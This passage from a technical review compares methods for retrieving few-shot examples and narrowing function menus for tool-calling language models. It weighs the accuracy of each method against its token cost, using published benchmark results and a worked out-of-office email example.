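All the rules so far compare the wording of requests, but similarly worded requests can need different workflows. Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, give the example of a pile of 100 blocks. "Put b1 on the table" and "put b100 on the table" differ in one word, but one block may be on top of the pile and the other at the bottom.

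#### When nothing in the pool is similar enough

Top-k retrieval always returns k examples, even if the best of them is a poor match. *TPTU-v2* (Kong, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) adds a minimum score. It ranks stored examples by cosine similarity and uses the top k if any of them exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it uses examples of how to use individual functions. In the office, if the pool held only C and D, with scores of 0.39 and 0.18, neither would exceed a threshold of 0.6, so the prompt might contain a simple call to `set_auto_reply` instead.

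Kong and colleagues designed this method for a commercial security system in which many functions are easy to confuse, because 45 functions serve 11 main purposes. Given the right functions, InternLM, an open model, answered 38.9% of the test questions correctly without examples and 95.6% with selected examples. Training the model and retrieving its functions automatically gave 80%, and adding selected examples raised that to 96.7%.

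These are among the largest reported gains from examples, but they don't show that the selection rule was responsible, because Kong and colleagues didn't test random or fixed examples, or the same rule without the threshold. The examples may have helped mainly by showing the model how this unusual system works, as they did for GPT-4o in AppWorld. The test was also small, with 100 questions, though the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 90.

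#### Filtering by candidate functions

Another approach is to guess which functions the task might need, then look for examples that use them. *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Alazraki and Rei, 2024) does this with TECTON, a system that solves maths problems using functions for operations such as multiplication. A small trained component attached to Llama 3 8B first proposes several candidate functions. TECTON then retrieves only solved examples whose answers use those candidates and puts them in the original model's prompt for the final choice.

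For the out-of-office request, the candidates might be `set_auto_reply` and `send_email`. The filter would then select A, B, C and D, and the model could see what each function is for. C would also show `get_head`, but only because its workflow happens to end with an email. If `set_auto_reply` were the only candidate, the filter would select just A and B, neither of which uses `get_head`.

Without the retrieval step, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 58.3% on problems that need one operation and from 20.6% to 13.2% on those that need several. It fell by 2.3 to 6.2 percentage points on four other sets of maths problems. The gains from retrieval may differ for office software, because these tests used at most 13 functions and models have already learned what multiplication does.

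#### Drafting a workflow first

Zhao and colleagues go further and have the model draft a complete plan, using random examples. They then look for stored plans that share a long run of steps with the draft. If Aᵢ and Aⱼ are two sequences of actions and L is the longest unbroken run that appears in both, their similarity is

```
sim(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) = |L|² / (|Aᵢ| × |Aⱼ|)
```

Identical sequences score 1, and sequences with no action in common score 0. If the model drafts the correct four-call workflow for the out-of-office request, A and B each share two calls with it and score 2² / (4 × 2) = 0.50. C shares `find_department` and `get_head` and scores 2² / (4 × 3) = 0.33. C no longer loses points for being about an audit, so the gap between B and C narrows, but A and B still rank highest.

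Comparing workflows therefore doesn't remove redundancy by itself. Zhao and colleagues discard examples with low scores, group the rest by similarity to one another and limit how many come from each group. They keep any example with an exceptionally high score, whatever its group. As a result, the number of examples varies with the request.

The tests mainly used four kinds of planning puzzle, with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 300 test problems of each kind. Choosing examples by the wording of the problem did worse than choosing at random in two of the four, and about the same in a third. In the fourth, a delivery puzzle, it did about as well as choosing examples by comparing plans. The wording measure counted shared words and used no embeddings, so it was weaker than the retrieval most systems use. The full method gained roughly 11 to 40 points over random selection in its best cases, and needed 27%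 fewer examples on average.

Choosing examples whose plans match the model's draft answer also helped when the test problems were harder than any example, with a gain of about 24 points over random selection. A partly correct draft can still match useful plans, but a bad one can lead to bad examples. The model also has to answer each request twice.

#### Comparing workflow graphs

A sequence can't represent calls that run side by side. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TopoSem*, compare workflows as graphs, in which an arrow shows that one call uses another's result. They count the changes needed to turn one graph into the other, such as adding or removing a call or an arrow. Replacing one call with another costs

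```
cost = 1 − (0.5 × similarity of the inputs + 0.5 × same function)
```

where "same function" is 1 or 0. Replacing a call with an identical one is free, and replacing it with a call to a different function on unrelated inputs costs 1. If G is the cheapest total, the similarity of two requests is exp(−(G + 0.01)), which is close to 1 for matching workflows and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

For TopoSem, Liu, Lu and colleagues train an embedding model to place requests close together if their workflows are similar, even when their wording isn't. The system can then use ordinary top-k retrieval to find examples for a new request, without first drafting a graph for it. It then groups the results and takes one from each group.

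The table shows the share of correct plans from Claude 3.7 on 1,000 requests to a public collection of functions, averaged over ten runs.

| How the examples were chosen | Correct plans |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.67 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 |
| Embeddings and keywords | 0.75 |
| Shared sequence of actions | 0.81 |
| TopoSem | 0.87 |

Examples chosen by ordinary embedding similarity did worse than no examples. But the test favours TopoSem in two ways. For each test request, the example pool held ten rewrites with the same workflow, so few of the tasks were truly unseen. The rewrites were also deliberately given a different story, which made the right examples hard to find by matching wording.

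On 100 further requests that the embedding model had not trained on, TopoSem scored 0.77, slightly below the 0.79 for shared sequences. Claude produced correct plans for 52 of the 57 requests that followed a familiar pattern, but for only 25 of the 43 with a new one. Many of the failures involved tracking shipments, which the training data did not cover. An embedding model trained on past workflows evidently learns which of them go together, and this helps less with unseen combinations.

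Training such a model would be excessive for an office with a small pool of examples. Ranking the examples by cosine similarity and then dropping near-duplicate workflows would be enough to replace B with C in the first table, because A and B call the same functions in the same order.

### How many examples to use

More examples can cover more of a request, but they also lengthen the prompt and bring in weaker matches. In *TopoSem*, accuracy fell once the number of retrieved examples passed a certain point, though removing redundant ones delayed the decline. On AppWorld, a second example trajectory raised the completion rate by at most a few points. Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty saw no benefit on WorkBench from giving 35 demonstrations of each function instead of five.

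An early test by LangChain, which makes software for building such agents, points the same way. In *Few-shot prompting to improve tool-calling performance* (2024), models had to choose which indexes to search for a question. Claude 3 Sonnet went from 16% without examples to 52% with the three examples most similar to the question. Across the models tested, three similar examples did better than three fixed ones, and usually as well as or better than all 13 in the pool.

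Two studies tested wider ranges in the number of examples, but both involve classification, in which the model only has to choose a label. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven models between 0 and 160 examples and asked them to sort software requirements, for example into functions the software must have and qualities such as speed or security.

On the larger collection, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples, then slowly declined as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse from the start. The pattern also depended on the task. When the models had to choose among a dozen categories, neither GPT model declined much, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples.

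Tang and colleagues also found that choosing examples by shared words, with more weight on words that are rare in the collection, beat choosing them by embedding similarity for almost every model. Software requirements use a fairly fixed vocabulary, which may explain why matching exact words worked so well. Function names and technical terms could have the same effect in function calling, so a developer has reason to test a keyword search before trying anything more elaborate.

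In *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows*, Verma and Counts (2026) had GPT-4o predict from activity logs whether a student would drop out of an online course. F1, averaged over the two outcomes, was 0.84 without examples and dipped slightly with one example per outcome. It rose to 0.89 with three per outcome and 0.90 with five (ten examples in total), then fell with 10 and 20 per outcome. They picked the examples at random, and suggest that the longer prompt caused the later decline.

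Developers can't copy the number of examples at either peak. An example in Tang and colleagues' test is a sentence and a label, whereas an AppWorld trajectory runs to thousands of tokens, so 20 trajectories use far more tokens than 20 labeled sentences. A classifier also needs examples of every category, while an agent needs examples of the functions and connections that its current request involves. For the out-of-office request, examples A and C already show all four functions, and a third example would be most useful if it connected `get_head` to `list_email_accounts`.

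## Can the function list be shortened without losing the right function?

An office with 500 functions can keep its prompts short by showing the model only the ten or so that look relevant to each request. A retriever picks them, usually by top-k retrieval on the function descriptions.

If the retriever misses a needed function, the model usually has no way to call it. Suppose a request needs m functions and the retriever finds each one with probability r, independently of the others. The probability that the menu contains all of them is then

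```
P(complete menu) = r^m
```

The out-of-office request needs four functions, so a retriever with r = 0.9 would return all four 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. Even a model that never made a mistake would fail on about a third of such requests, and a model that succeeds 95% of the time when it has all four functions would succeed 62% of the time overall. *Toolshed*, a 2025 paper on tool retrieval by Lumer, Subbiah and colleagues, estimates an agent's accuracy in much the same way, multiplying the retriever's accuracy by the accuracy of a model that has only k functions.

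In practice, the misses are not independent. `find_department` and `get_head` both resemble "the head of design", so a retriever that finds one will probably find the other. Similar functions also compete for the same k places. The same average recall can therefore leave very different shares of the shortened lists complete. With an average recall of 0.9 on four-function requests, 90% of the lists are complete if the retriever finds none of the needed functions for one request in ten and all of them for the rest, but only 60% are complete if it never misses more than one function per request.

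*Tools Are Not Islands* cites measurements that show a similar gap between recall and completeness. On ToolBench, a benchmark built from thousands of public web services, a retriever's top three results contained 68.6% of the needed functions on average, but the complete set for only 39.7% of requests.

An agent can sometimes exceed this ceiling because a different function can do the same job. With another retriever in that paper, the top five results contained all the reference functions for 61.1% of requests, but GPT-4, acting as judge, passed 64.1% of the agent's answers.

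### Why needed functions rank too low

Near-duplicate functions can take the place of needed ones in a shortened list. In an example from *Tools Are Not Islands*, a traveller wants flights from Chicago to Tokyo, a hotel, a weather forecast and a budget converted into yen. Three flight functions score 0.92, 0.89 and 0.87, the hotel function 0.80, the weather function 0.55 and the currency converter 0.32. Keeping only the top four (k = 4) leaves the three flight functions and the hotel function, so the list lacks the weather function and the currency converter.

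Raising k to 6 would fix that menu because the request mentions the weather and yen. It might not help with `list_email_accounts`, since nothing in the out-of-office request suggests that function. In a pool of 500, dozens of functions that mention replies, managers or design could rank above it.

### Richer descriptions and rewritten requests

Lumer and colleagues change both texts that the retriever compares. They embed each function's name, description and arguments together with key topics and questions a user might ask. A language model writes the topics and questions in advance. A function that retrieves a database record might get the question "Fetch me the record for ID 243", which looks much more like a real request than a technical description does.

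When a request arrives, a language model corrects its spelling, replaces unclear pronouns and splits it into steps. It also writes several versions of each step, and the retriever searches with all of them. The model then reranks the results and discards irrelevant functions. If something still seems missing, the agent can search again.

Splitting the request into steps could solve the out-of-office problem. A model with general knowledge of email might write the step "find the email account of the head of design", which is close to the description of `list_email_accounts`. It would be less likely to produce a step that exists only in one company's software.

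The table shows recall in the top five results, in per cent. The earlier retriever is a different system on Seal-Tools than on ToolE.

| Test set | Keyword search | Earlier retriever | Toolshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal-Tools, about 3,500 functions | 41.0 | 48.0 | 87.6 |
| ToolE, one function needed | 46.2 | 87.1 | 92.8 |
| ToolE, several functions needed | 33.5 | 80.1 | 89.4 |

Lumer and colleagues credit the large gain on Seal-Tools mainly to splitting the request. But the comparison changes every part of the method at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from splitting. Toolshed gained much less on ToolE, possibly because the competing method there already added invented questions to its descriptions.

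Both test sets also suit this kind of retrieval. Lumer and colleagues chose them because their functions overlap little, after finding vague descriptions and interchangeable functions in other collections. Finding the right function would be harder in an office with separate functions for personal accounts and shared mailboxes. If recall on a four-function request were 89.4%, the independence formula would still give only a 64% chance that the shortened list contains all four functions.

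### Retrieving again at each step

A retriever can choose a new function list at each step instead of choosing one before the model starts. Patel, Belli and colleagues (2025) do this in *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling*, using both the request and the functions already in the plan. They designed the method for small models that run on phones.

The retriever learns from solved examples which functions tend to follow which. After `find_department` and `get_head`, the next call is usually `list_email_accounts` if the request is about an email setting, or `send_email` if the request is to pass on a message. The retriever can therefore suggest `list_email_accounts` even though nothing in the request resembles the function's description.

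Patel, Belli and colleagues built two versions:

- The clustering version groups similar past requests, with about ten examples to a group. For each group, it records how often each function followed a given series of calls. It matches a new request to the nearest group and looks up what usually comes next.
- The classifier version embeds the request and the calls so far as one text. A single trained layer then gives every function a probability of being next, and the menu contains those above a threshold.

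In one test request, the user asks the agent to summarise a PDF, add the summary to some notes and email the file to a professor. The plan already opens and summarises the file, so the next function should either add to the notes or look up the professor's address. A retriever that used only the last call spread its probability over seven functions, because people do many different things after summarising a PDF. One that used only the request suggested opening and summarising the file again. The classifier version suggested both correct functions, plus the one for writing an email.

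The table shows how often the top-ranked function was correct in TinyAgent, a set of everyday tasks involving apps such as email and notes.

| What the retriever used | Plans of length 2 | Length 5 | Length 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last function only | 44.6% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
| Request only | 50.0% | 21.7% | 12.9% |
| Both, clustering version | 88.6% | 60.3% | 49.7% |
| Both, classifier version | 96.3% | 88.5% | 85.1% |

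The request-only retriever declines sharply because its suggestions stay the same as the plan progresses. The clustering version also declines, probably because few past examples share a long series of calls with the current plan.

Retrieving a shorter list at each step makes each search easier, because the list needs to include only the next function. Retrieval still limits accuracy, since a workflow can fail if even one list omits the right function. With the classifier version, Qwen3-4B chose the right function at 80.7% of steps on TinyAgent, up from 59.6% with the full list. The share of workflows in which it got every function and argument right rose from 5.0% to only 16.9%.

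The method is seriously limited on unseen tasks because the classifier has one output for each function in its training examples and can't suggest a function added later. Patel, Belli and colleagues acknowledge that all retrievers of this kind fail when the functions or their dependencies are entirely new. They suggest showing the model every function when the retriever's confidence is low. The classifier also needs a lot of data. Its accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000 examples and stopped improving at around 10,000.

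### Scoring whole sets of functions

In the Tokyo example, the second flight function scores 0.89 whether or not the menu already has a flight function. HYSET, the system in *Tools Are Not Islands*, scores complete sets instead, so a set with three flight functions can lose to one that covers all four parts of the trip. For a request x and a candidate set E of m functions, the score is

```
F(x, E) = match(x, E) + Σ over pairs a, b in E of  zₐᵀ Mₘ z_b
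```

The first term averages how well each function matches the request, giving more weight to better matches. The second adds up how well each pair of functions goes together. The vector zₐ represents function a, and Mₘ is a matrix of weights. HYSET learns zₐ and Mₘ from past requests and the functions they needed.

It learns a separate grid for each set size because functions combine differently in small and large tasks. On ToolBench, the weather function and the currency converter appear together in 0.4% of two-function sets but in 23% of four-function sets. A set of four has six pairs and a set of two has one, which would explain a sixfold difference, but the actual difference is almost sixtyfold.

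HYSET can't score every possible set from a pool of 13,860 functions, so it first narrows the pool to 20. It picks the 15 functions that best match the request, then adds the five that go best with those 15. This second step can include a function like `list_email_accounts` despite its low similarity to the request. HYSET then scores all 21,699 sets of one to five functions from these 20. The search takes about 12 milliseconds, roughly twice as long as a simple embedding search.

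HYSET's top five results contained every needed function for 77.6% of requests, compared with 70.0% for the best rival. Removing the pair scores reduced HYSET's share to 67.4%, but removing the five complementary functions reduced it by only about 1%. Most of the gain on ToolBench therefore seems to come from choosing better among functions that already matched the request, rather than from recovering unstated steps.

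The agent's pass rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 64.1% with the best rival retriever to 69.7%. Part of that advantage came from extra training on whether the agent had succeeded. When the strongest rivals received the same training, the best of them reached 66.9%. The agent was an old 7-billion-parameter model, so the gain might differ with a current one.

HYSET is less accurate on new functions but still useful, because it starts from their descriptions. Completeness was 70.7% for functions held out of training and 65.3% when entire categories were held out. Five labelled requests from each new category raised the second figure to 71.4%, so solved examples can improve the shortened function list even when they never appear in the prompt.

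### Letting the model search

A model can also search for functions itself. If it finds `set_auto_reply` first, it can read in the schema that the function needs an `account_id`, and then search for a way to get one. The search for `list_email_accounts` then depends on the schema and on the model detecting that the `account_id` is missing, rather than on the wording of the original request.

*ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained two small Qwen models to search a pool of 16,000 tools. At each turn, the model writes a query and reads the descriptions of the five best matches. It can search several times before it chooses a final set. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and rewards strengthen the behaviour that worked.

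A reward for the final answer alone does little to show which searches helped. Dai and colleagues therefore reward a search when it finds a needed tool for the first time, and give a larger reward if other attempts at the same request missed that tool. They reward the final choice only in attempts where the searches found every needed tool, so that the model doesn't learn to guess. For the first 30% of the training data, each search covers only one category, such as sports or finance, so the results are full of similar tools and the model has to learn the differences between them.

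The table shows results on test requests from the same pool. An exact match means the model chose every needed tool and no others. F1 gives partial credit, as in the test with renamed Google Cloud commands.

| Model | Exact match, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.6 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 16.9 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 31.6 | 53.1 |
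| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 27.8 | 51.3 |

Training brought the small models close to much larger ones, but no model in the test chose exactly the right set for even 40% of requests. Exact matching probably understates their performance, because several of the 16,000 tools in the pool can often do the same job, and only the reference set counts as correct.

Finding a tool and choosing it were quite separate skills. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B found 72.4% of the needed tools in its searches but included only 11.0% in its final answers. After training, it found slightly fewer (68.0%) but included many more (51.1%). Measuring only retrieval would have suggested that training made this model worse.

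Without the reward for individual searches, the model searched about twice per request instead of four times, and the share of needed tools it found fell from 68.0% to 45.6%.

The models that Dai and colleagues trained also did better on AppWorld, whose apps were not part of the training. GPT-5 mini wrote the code, using the functions that the Qwen models had selected. It completed 33.4% of the tasks with selections from the trained Qwen2.5-7B and 13.3% with selections from the untrained version. This suggests that the improvement came partly from learning how to search for functions, rather than from learning a particular pool.

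### How many functions to show

Recall never falls as the function list gets longer, even if the retriever is useless. Picking 50 functions at random from a pool of 58 finds 86% of the needed ones on average. A recall of 90% would therefore be barely better than chance for a list of 50, though it would be impressive for a list of five.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a measure that corrects for this. They call it bits over random:

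```
BoR    = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)
P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)
```

P_obs is the share of requests on which the retriever succeeds, and P_rand is the share on which a random choice of k functions would succeed. N is the size of the pool, R is the number of relevant functions, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each additional bit doubles the retriever's success rate relative to chance, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

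In this formula, success means finding at least one relevant function. Repantis, Singh and colleagues apply it to a pool of 58 functions, based on a case that Anthropic described, and assume that four are relevant. A random selection of 20 functions would include a relevant one 83% of the time, so even a perfect retriever could score only 0.28 bits. They call this "degraded" and describe showing all 58 as a collapse.

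But the out-of-office workflow needs all four of its functions, and finding one of them is no use by itself. The same kind of calculation gives very different results if success requires the complete set:

| Functions shown, of 58 | Chance of at least one | Highest possible score | Chance of all four | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits | 0.001% | 16.4 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits | 1.1% | 6.5 bits |
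| 50 | 99.98% | 0 bits | 54% | 0.9 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits |

A retriever that reliably includes all four functions in a menu of 20 does far better than random selection, which would include them all about once in 90 tries. Repantis, Singh and colleagues mention that the measure can use stricter rules for success, but their warning about menus of 20 depends on the lenient rule.

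A score of zero also doesn't mean that the model will fail. Showing every function scores zero by definition, because the retriever has made no choice, yet the models that Patel, Sen and colleagues tested lost little accuracy when given a long list of unrelated functions. In *The 99% Success Paradox*, the evidence that longer lists reduce accuracy comes from documents, not functions. A model's accuracy at classifying texts fell from 66% to 50% with one retriever and from 68% to 58% with another when it received 100 retrieved documents instead of 10. Each figure is based on 50 questions.

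#### A different length for each request

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, use the measure to choose how many functions to show the model for each request. A small program goes down the retriever's ranked list and decides after each function whether to stop. During training, it receives a reward of −log₂(P_rand) if the right function is among those shown, and zero otherwise. With a pool of 500 functions, the reward for including the right one is about 7 bits if three are shown and about 2 bits if 100 are shown. The program therefore learns to stop early when the top result looks clearly right and to continue when it doesn't.

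When keyword search ranked 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard, the program's menus averaged 7.4 functions and contained the right one for 90.3% of requests. A fixed menu of 50 functions did hardly better, at 90.8%. But the program depends on a good ranking. In a test with 100 candidates per request, keyword search ranked functions badly, and the program's menus averaged 81 functions. With embedding search on the same data, they averaged about two.

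Repantis, Gawde and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose a function from each menu for 120 requests, each with one correct answer. They retrained the program for this test, and it learned to show fewer functions.

| Menu | Average length | Contained the right function | Claude chose it, if present | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 1.0 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adjusted to the request | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
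| Five functions | 5.0 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The fourth column, which Repantis, Gawde and colleagues emphasise, compares different sets of requests. Claude chose more accurately from the shorter menus there, but a short menu contains the right function mostly when the request is easy, and Claude is also more accurate on easy requests. On the 23 requests where the right function ranked second to fifth, Claude chose correctly 61% of the time from five functions. From the adjusted menus, it chose correctly 77% of the time when the right function was included, but only about 48% of the time overall.

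The fixed menu of five functions gave the most correct answers overall, but it beat the adjusted menus by only two requests. Some of the errors with five functions may not have been real, because the combined pool contains near-duplicate functions, such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and only one counts as correct.

If distractors rarely mislead a model, a developer has good reason to make the function list somewhat longer than the task seems to need, because a missing function usually makes the task impossible. A very short list is easier to justify for small models like Qwen2.5-1.5B, which distractors mislead more often.

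### Search features from model providers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now offer function search in their services. Google added its version in November 2026. *Introducing Tool Retrieval in the Gemini API* (Loher and Kassner, 2026) presents it as a way to give agents hundreds of tools while using fewer tokens.

According to Newsroom America's *Google Adds Tool Retrieval to Gemini API to Cut Token Costs* (2026), a developer turns on tool retrieval and marks the functions whose arguments should be held back. The model still receives every function's name and description. When the model needs a marked function, it names it, and Google's server adds the full schema within the same request. Developers can leave frequently used functions fully loaded. Google says that sending every schema makes tool choice less accurate as the list grows, but this is the company's own account of its product.

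All the names and descriptions stay in the prompt, so no similarity ranking can leave out `list_email_accounts`. The model might still not load it at first, because the argument list that shows why it needs an account identifier is missing until it loads `set_auto_reply`. It can then load `list_email_accounts` too. However, the list of names and descriptions still grows with the pool. For very large pools, Newsroom America describes an alternative in which the developer's own program does the search, but this adds an exchange with the server for each search.

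OpenAI lets GPT-5.4 and later models search for functions. Developers can group functions under a shared name and description, and the model sees only the name and description until it loads the functions inside. This keeps the prompt shorter than a full list would, but the model can easily miss a function if its group is badly described. Choosing a group first can still work much better than searching all the functions together. In ToolBottleneckBench, a single search over all functions exposed the required ones in 19.4% of cases, compared with 77.8% when the search first chose the right connector (the link to a particular application).

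Anthropic's search also loads held-back functions on demand. It is on by default in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, according to *Tool search hid 40,170 tokens from our first request*, a post on the developer blog rulestack. Many programmers therefore already use a shortened function list without having chosen one. If the agent fails to use a function they have installed, they may need to check whether it loaded the function's schema before they blame the model's reasoning.

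## What do functions and examples cost in tokens?

In a multi-step task, the harness resends the whole prompt on every turn (one prompt and the model's reply). A 235-token schema therefore adds 2,350 input tokens over ten turns, even if the model never calls the function.

### A formula for input tokens

```
input tokens = Σ over turns t of ( I + v × s + k × e + Hₜ )
```

I is the length of the instructions and the request, v is the number of functions in the visible menu, and s is the average length of a schema. The prompt also has k solved examples with an average length of e. Hₜ is the history at turn t, which consists of all the earlier calls and their results. If each turn adds h tokens to the history, the harness sends 45h tokens of history over ten turns, because it re-sends the first call and its result nine times, the second eight times, and so on.

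Suppose an office has 200 functions and the model needs ten turns. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, reports that 200 functions took up about 47,000 tokens per turn, or 235 each. The table assumes 1,000 tokens of instructions and 300 tokens of new history per turn. It allows 100 tokens for a short solved example, more than the audit example needs, and 8,000 for a trajectory, as in AppWorld.

| Input tokens over ten turns | 200 functions, no examples | 10 functions, 2 short examples | 10 functions, 2 trajectories |
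|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Schemas | 470,000 | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| Examples | 0 | 2,000 | 160,000 |
| History | 13,500 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| **Total** | **493,500** | **49,000** | **207,000** |

The short menu with two short examples uses a tenth as many tokens as the full menu. Replacing those examples with trajectories quadruples the total, so a developer who has shortened the menu may find that the examples now use the most tokens.

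The formula leaves out the retriever's cost and the cost of output tokens, which are fewer than input tokens but more expensive. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to *Prompt caching*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation.

### When an example pays for itself

An example adds its own length to every turn, but it can also make some turns unnecessary. If a task would take n turns without the example and the example saves d of them, it reduces the total when

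```
e × (n − d) < combined length of the d prompts it saves
```

With ten functions and no examples, the prompt at the tenth turn is 6,050 tokens long. An example that eliminates this turn still appears in the other nine, so it reduces the total token count if it is shorter than about 670 tokens. A short workflow is well under that limit, but an 8,000-token trajectory would have to eliminate seven of the ten turns to reduce the total. With all 200 functions in the prompt, each turn uses so many tokens that the same trajectory would only have to eliminate two.

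Some examples add tokens without reducing the number of decisions an agent makes. In *JustRUA*, the two-armed robot needed an average of 67.7 decisions per episode by default and 71.1 with a written record of a successful attempt. The record was about 16,000 characters long, or roughly 4,000 tokens, so it added about 284,000 input tokens per episode if it stayed in the prompt for every decision. A library of notes that the agent built for itself reduced the average to 60.9 decisions.

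Counting tokens per attempt also leaves out the work of repeating a failed attempt or having a person finish it, which may be necessary. Gupta and colleagues found that providing one similar trajectory as an example raised completion on AppWorld from 35.1% to 64.0%. That would cut the tokens per completed task by 45% even if each attempt used as many tokens as before.

### How costs grow with the tool pool

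Liu and colleagues measured this cost on 150 OfficePrism tasks, with four models and two harnesses. Each task belonged to one area of business, such as information technology. They increased the pool from the 158 functions for one area to the 898 for all seven. They also compared listing every function in the pool with providing a search function.

| | Tokens per task, 158 functions | Tokens per task, 898 functions | Change in accuracy |
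|---|---|---|---|
| All schemas in the prompt | 294,000 | 1,144,000 | −5.1 points |
| Search | 206,000 | 237,000 | −3.1 points |

With the full menu, each extra function added about 1,150 tokens per task. The two harnesses took around eight and twelve steps per task on the main benchmark. At ten steps, the increase is 115 tokens per schema per step, about what the formula predicts.

Search used 30% fewer tokens with the small pool and 79% fewer with the large one. Its advantage in accuracy is much less certain, because the two declines differ by only two points and Liu and colleagues give no margin of error. The added functions also came from other areas of business, so most were probably easy to rule out. A pool of near-duplicates might affect both methods differently.

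On the main benchmark, with 135 to 198 functions per task, search was only slightly more accurate than giving the model the full list. It scored higher in 30 of 50 pairings of a model with a harness, lower in 19 and the same in one. The median gain was 1.1 points, but results ranged from a loss of 9.6 to a gain of 11.2. The harness seems to matter, since search did better in eight of ten pairings with Claude Code but worse in eight of ten with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

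Liu and colleagues chose 120 of the 420 tasks partly by how models did in a pilot, and they broke ties in favour of tasks that suited search. This selection doesn't explain the result, because search still won 30 pairings and lost 17 on the other 300 tasks.

Search took more steps in all 50 pairings, with a median of 4.7 extra steps per task. It can still save tokens because each prompt is shorter, but it saves less when there are fewer functions to search. With few enough functions, the extra steps would use more tokens than the schemas they replace.

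### Keeping results out of the prompt

A search function shortens the menu but leaves the history untouched. Rai tested a design called code mode that reduces both. The model writes a script that calls several functions, and only the script's final output enters the prompt. The study compared four configurations:

- **Plain:** the prompt contains every schema, the model makes JSON calls, and every result goes into the prompt.
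- **Router with JSON:** a separate model first picks a few functions, and the agent calls them in JSON.
- **Code mode:** the agent sees only two functions, one that searches for others and one that runs a script.
- **Router with code:** a separate model picks the functions, and the agent writes a script that uses them.

On 119 tasks with 42 functions, Qwen3.8-27B used 26,602 tokens per task in the plain configuration and succeeded on 85.7% of tasks. The router with JSON cut this to 15,099 tokens, with 82.4% success. Code mode used 4,362 tokens and succeeded on 99.2%. Adding a router to code mode increased token use to 5,703, with 98.3% success. Two other agents, built on Gemma and Nemotron models, used 70% and 90% fewer tokens in code mode than in the plain configuration.

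Rai then increased the number of functions to 200 and 2,000 for three of the configurations, using Qwen and ten tasks.

| Functions | Plain | Code mode | Router with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16,076 tokens, 9 of 10 tasks | 4,112 tokens, 10 of 10 | 5,045 tokens, 10 of 10 |
| 200 | 148,047 tokens, 8 of 10 | 7,766 tokens, 10 of 10 | 15,176 tokens, 10 of 10 |
| 2,000 | Prompt too long, 0 of 10 | 11,942 tokens, 9 of 10 | 31,016 tokens, 9 of 10 |

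Ten tasks with one random seed can't establish small differences. In an earlier run with ten other tasks, the plain configuration used 87,460 tokens per task with 42 functions, over five times the figure in the table. The gap between 148,047 and 7,766 tokens is large enough to take seriously, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

Longer descriptions can save tokens in code mode. A script has to process results the model has not yet seen, so Rai added a note to each function describing the form of its return value. Without these notes, success fell by 22.7 points for Gemma and 39.5 for Nemotron, and both used thousands more tokens per task. Qwen succeeded about as often but used about 1,600 more tokens.

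#### The cost of a missed retrieval

The router could choose only from candidates that an embedding search had found. The search limited the router's recall to 0.65 with 200 functions and 0.44 with 2,000, so the agent often lacked something it needed.

In Rai's first version, the agent could request more functions without limit. Each request added more long schemas to the prompt, and some tasks reached 23 calls and 900,000 tokens. With 2,000 functions, the agent used an average of 370,482 tokens per task and completed only four of the ten tasks.

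Rai replaced this with a retry in code mode over all the functions, followed by at most two requests for more. The average fell to 34,490 tokens, and the agent completed nine tasks. Code mode without a router also completed nine in that run, using 14,255 tokens. Recovering from the router's many incomplete menus therefore took more tokens than its short menus saved.

### Cutting functions and examples together

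Gschwind, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) shortened both parts of the prompt at once in *Classifier-Augmented Generation for Structured Workflow Prediction*. They worked with IBM DataStage, a program for moving and transforming data. A user describes a job, and the model lists the stages it needs, such as sorting or joining tables. A stage is much like a function, but at this point the model only has to name it.

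Their first prompt contained 142 solved examples and a one-line description of each of the 142 stages. It used almost 14,000 tokens per request, an average of about 50 per description or example.

For the shorter prompt, a language model splits the request into parts, and a small trained classifier suggests a stage for each. A keyword search adds any stage whose name or synonym appears in the request. This prompt contains only these candidates and about 40 examples that use at least one of them. It takes 4,000 to 4,700 tokens, roughly two thirds fewer than the longer prompt.

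The table shows the percentage of 1,010 requests for which each model listed the right stages, and the same percentage for just the requests that needed at least two stages.

| Model | Long prompt: all | Two or more stages | Short prompt: all | Two or more stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.1 | 23.2 | 90.1 | 73.2 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 88.0 | 77.7 | 94.0 | 85.2 |
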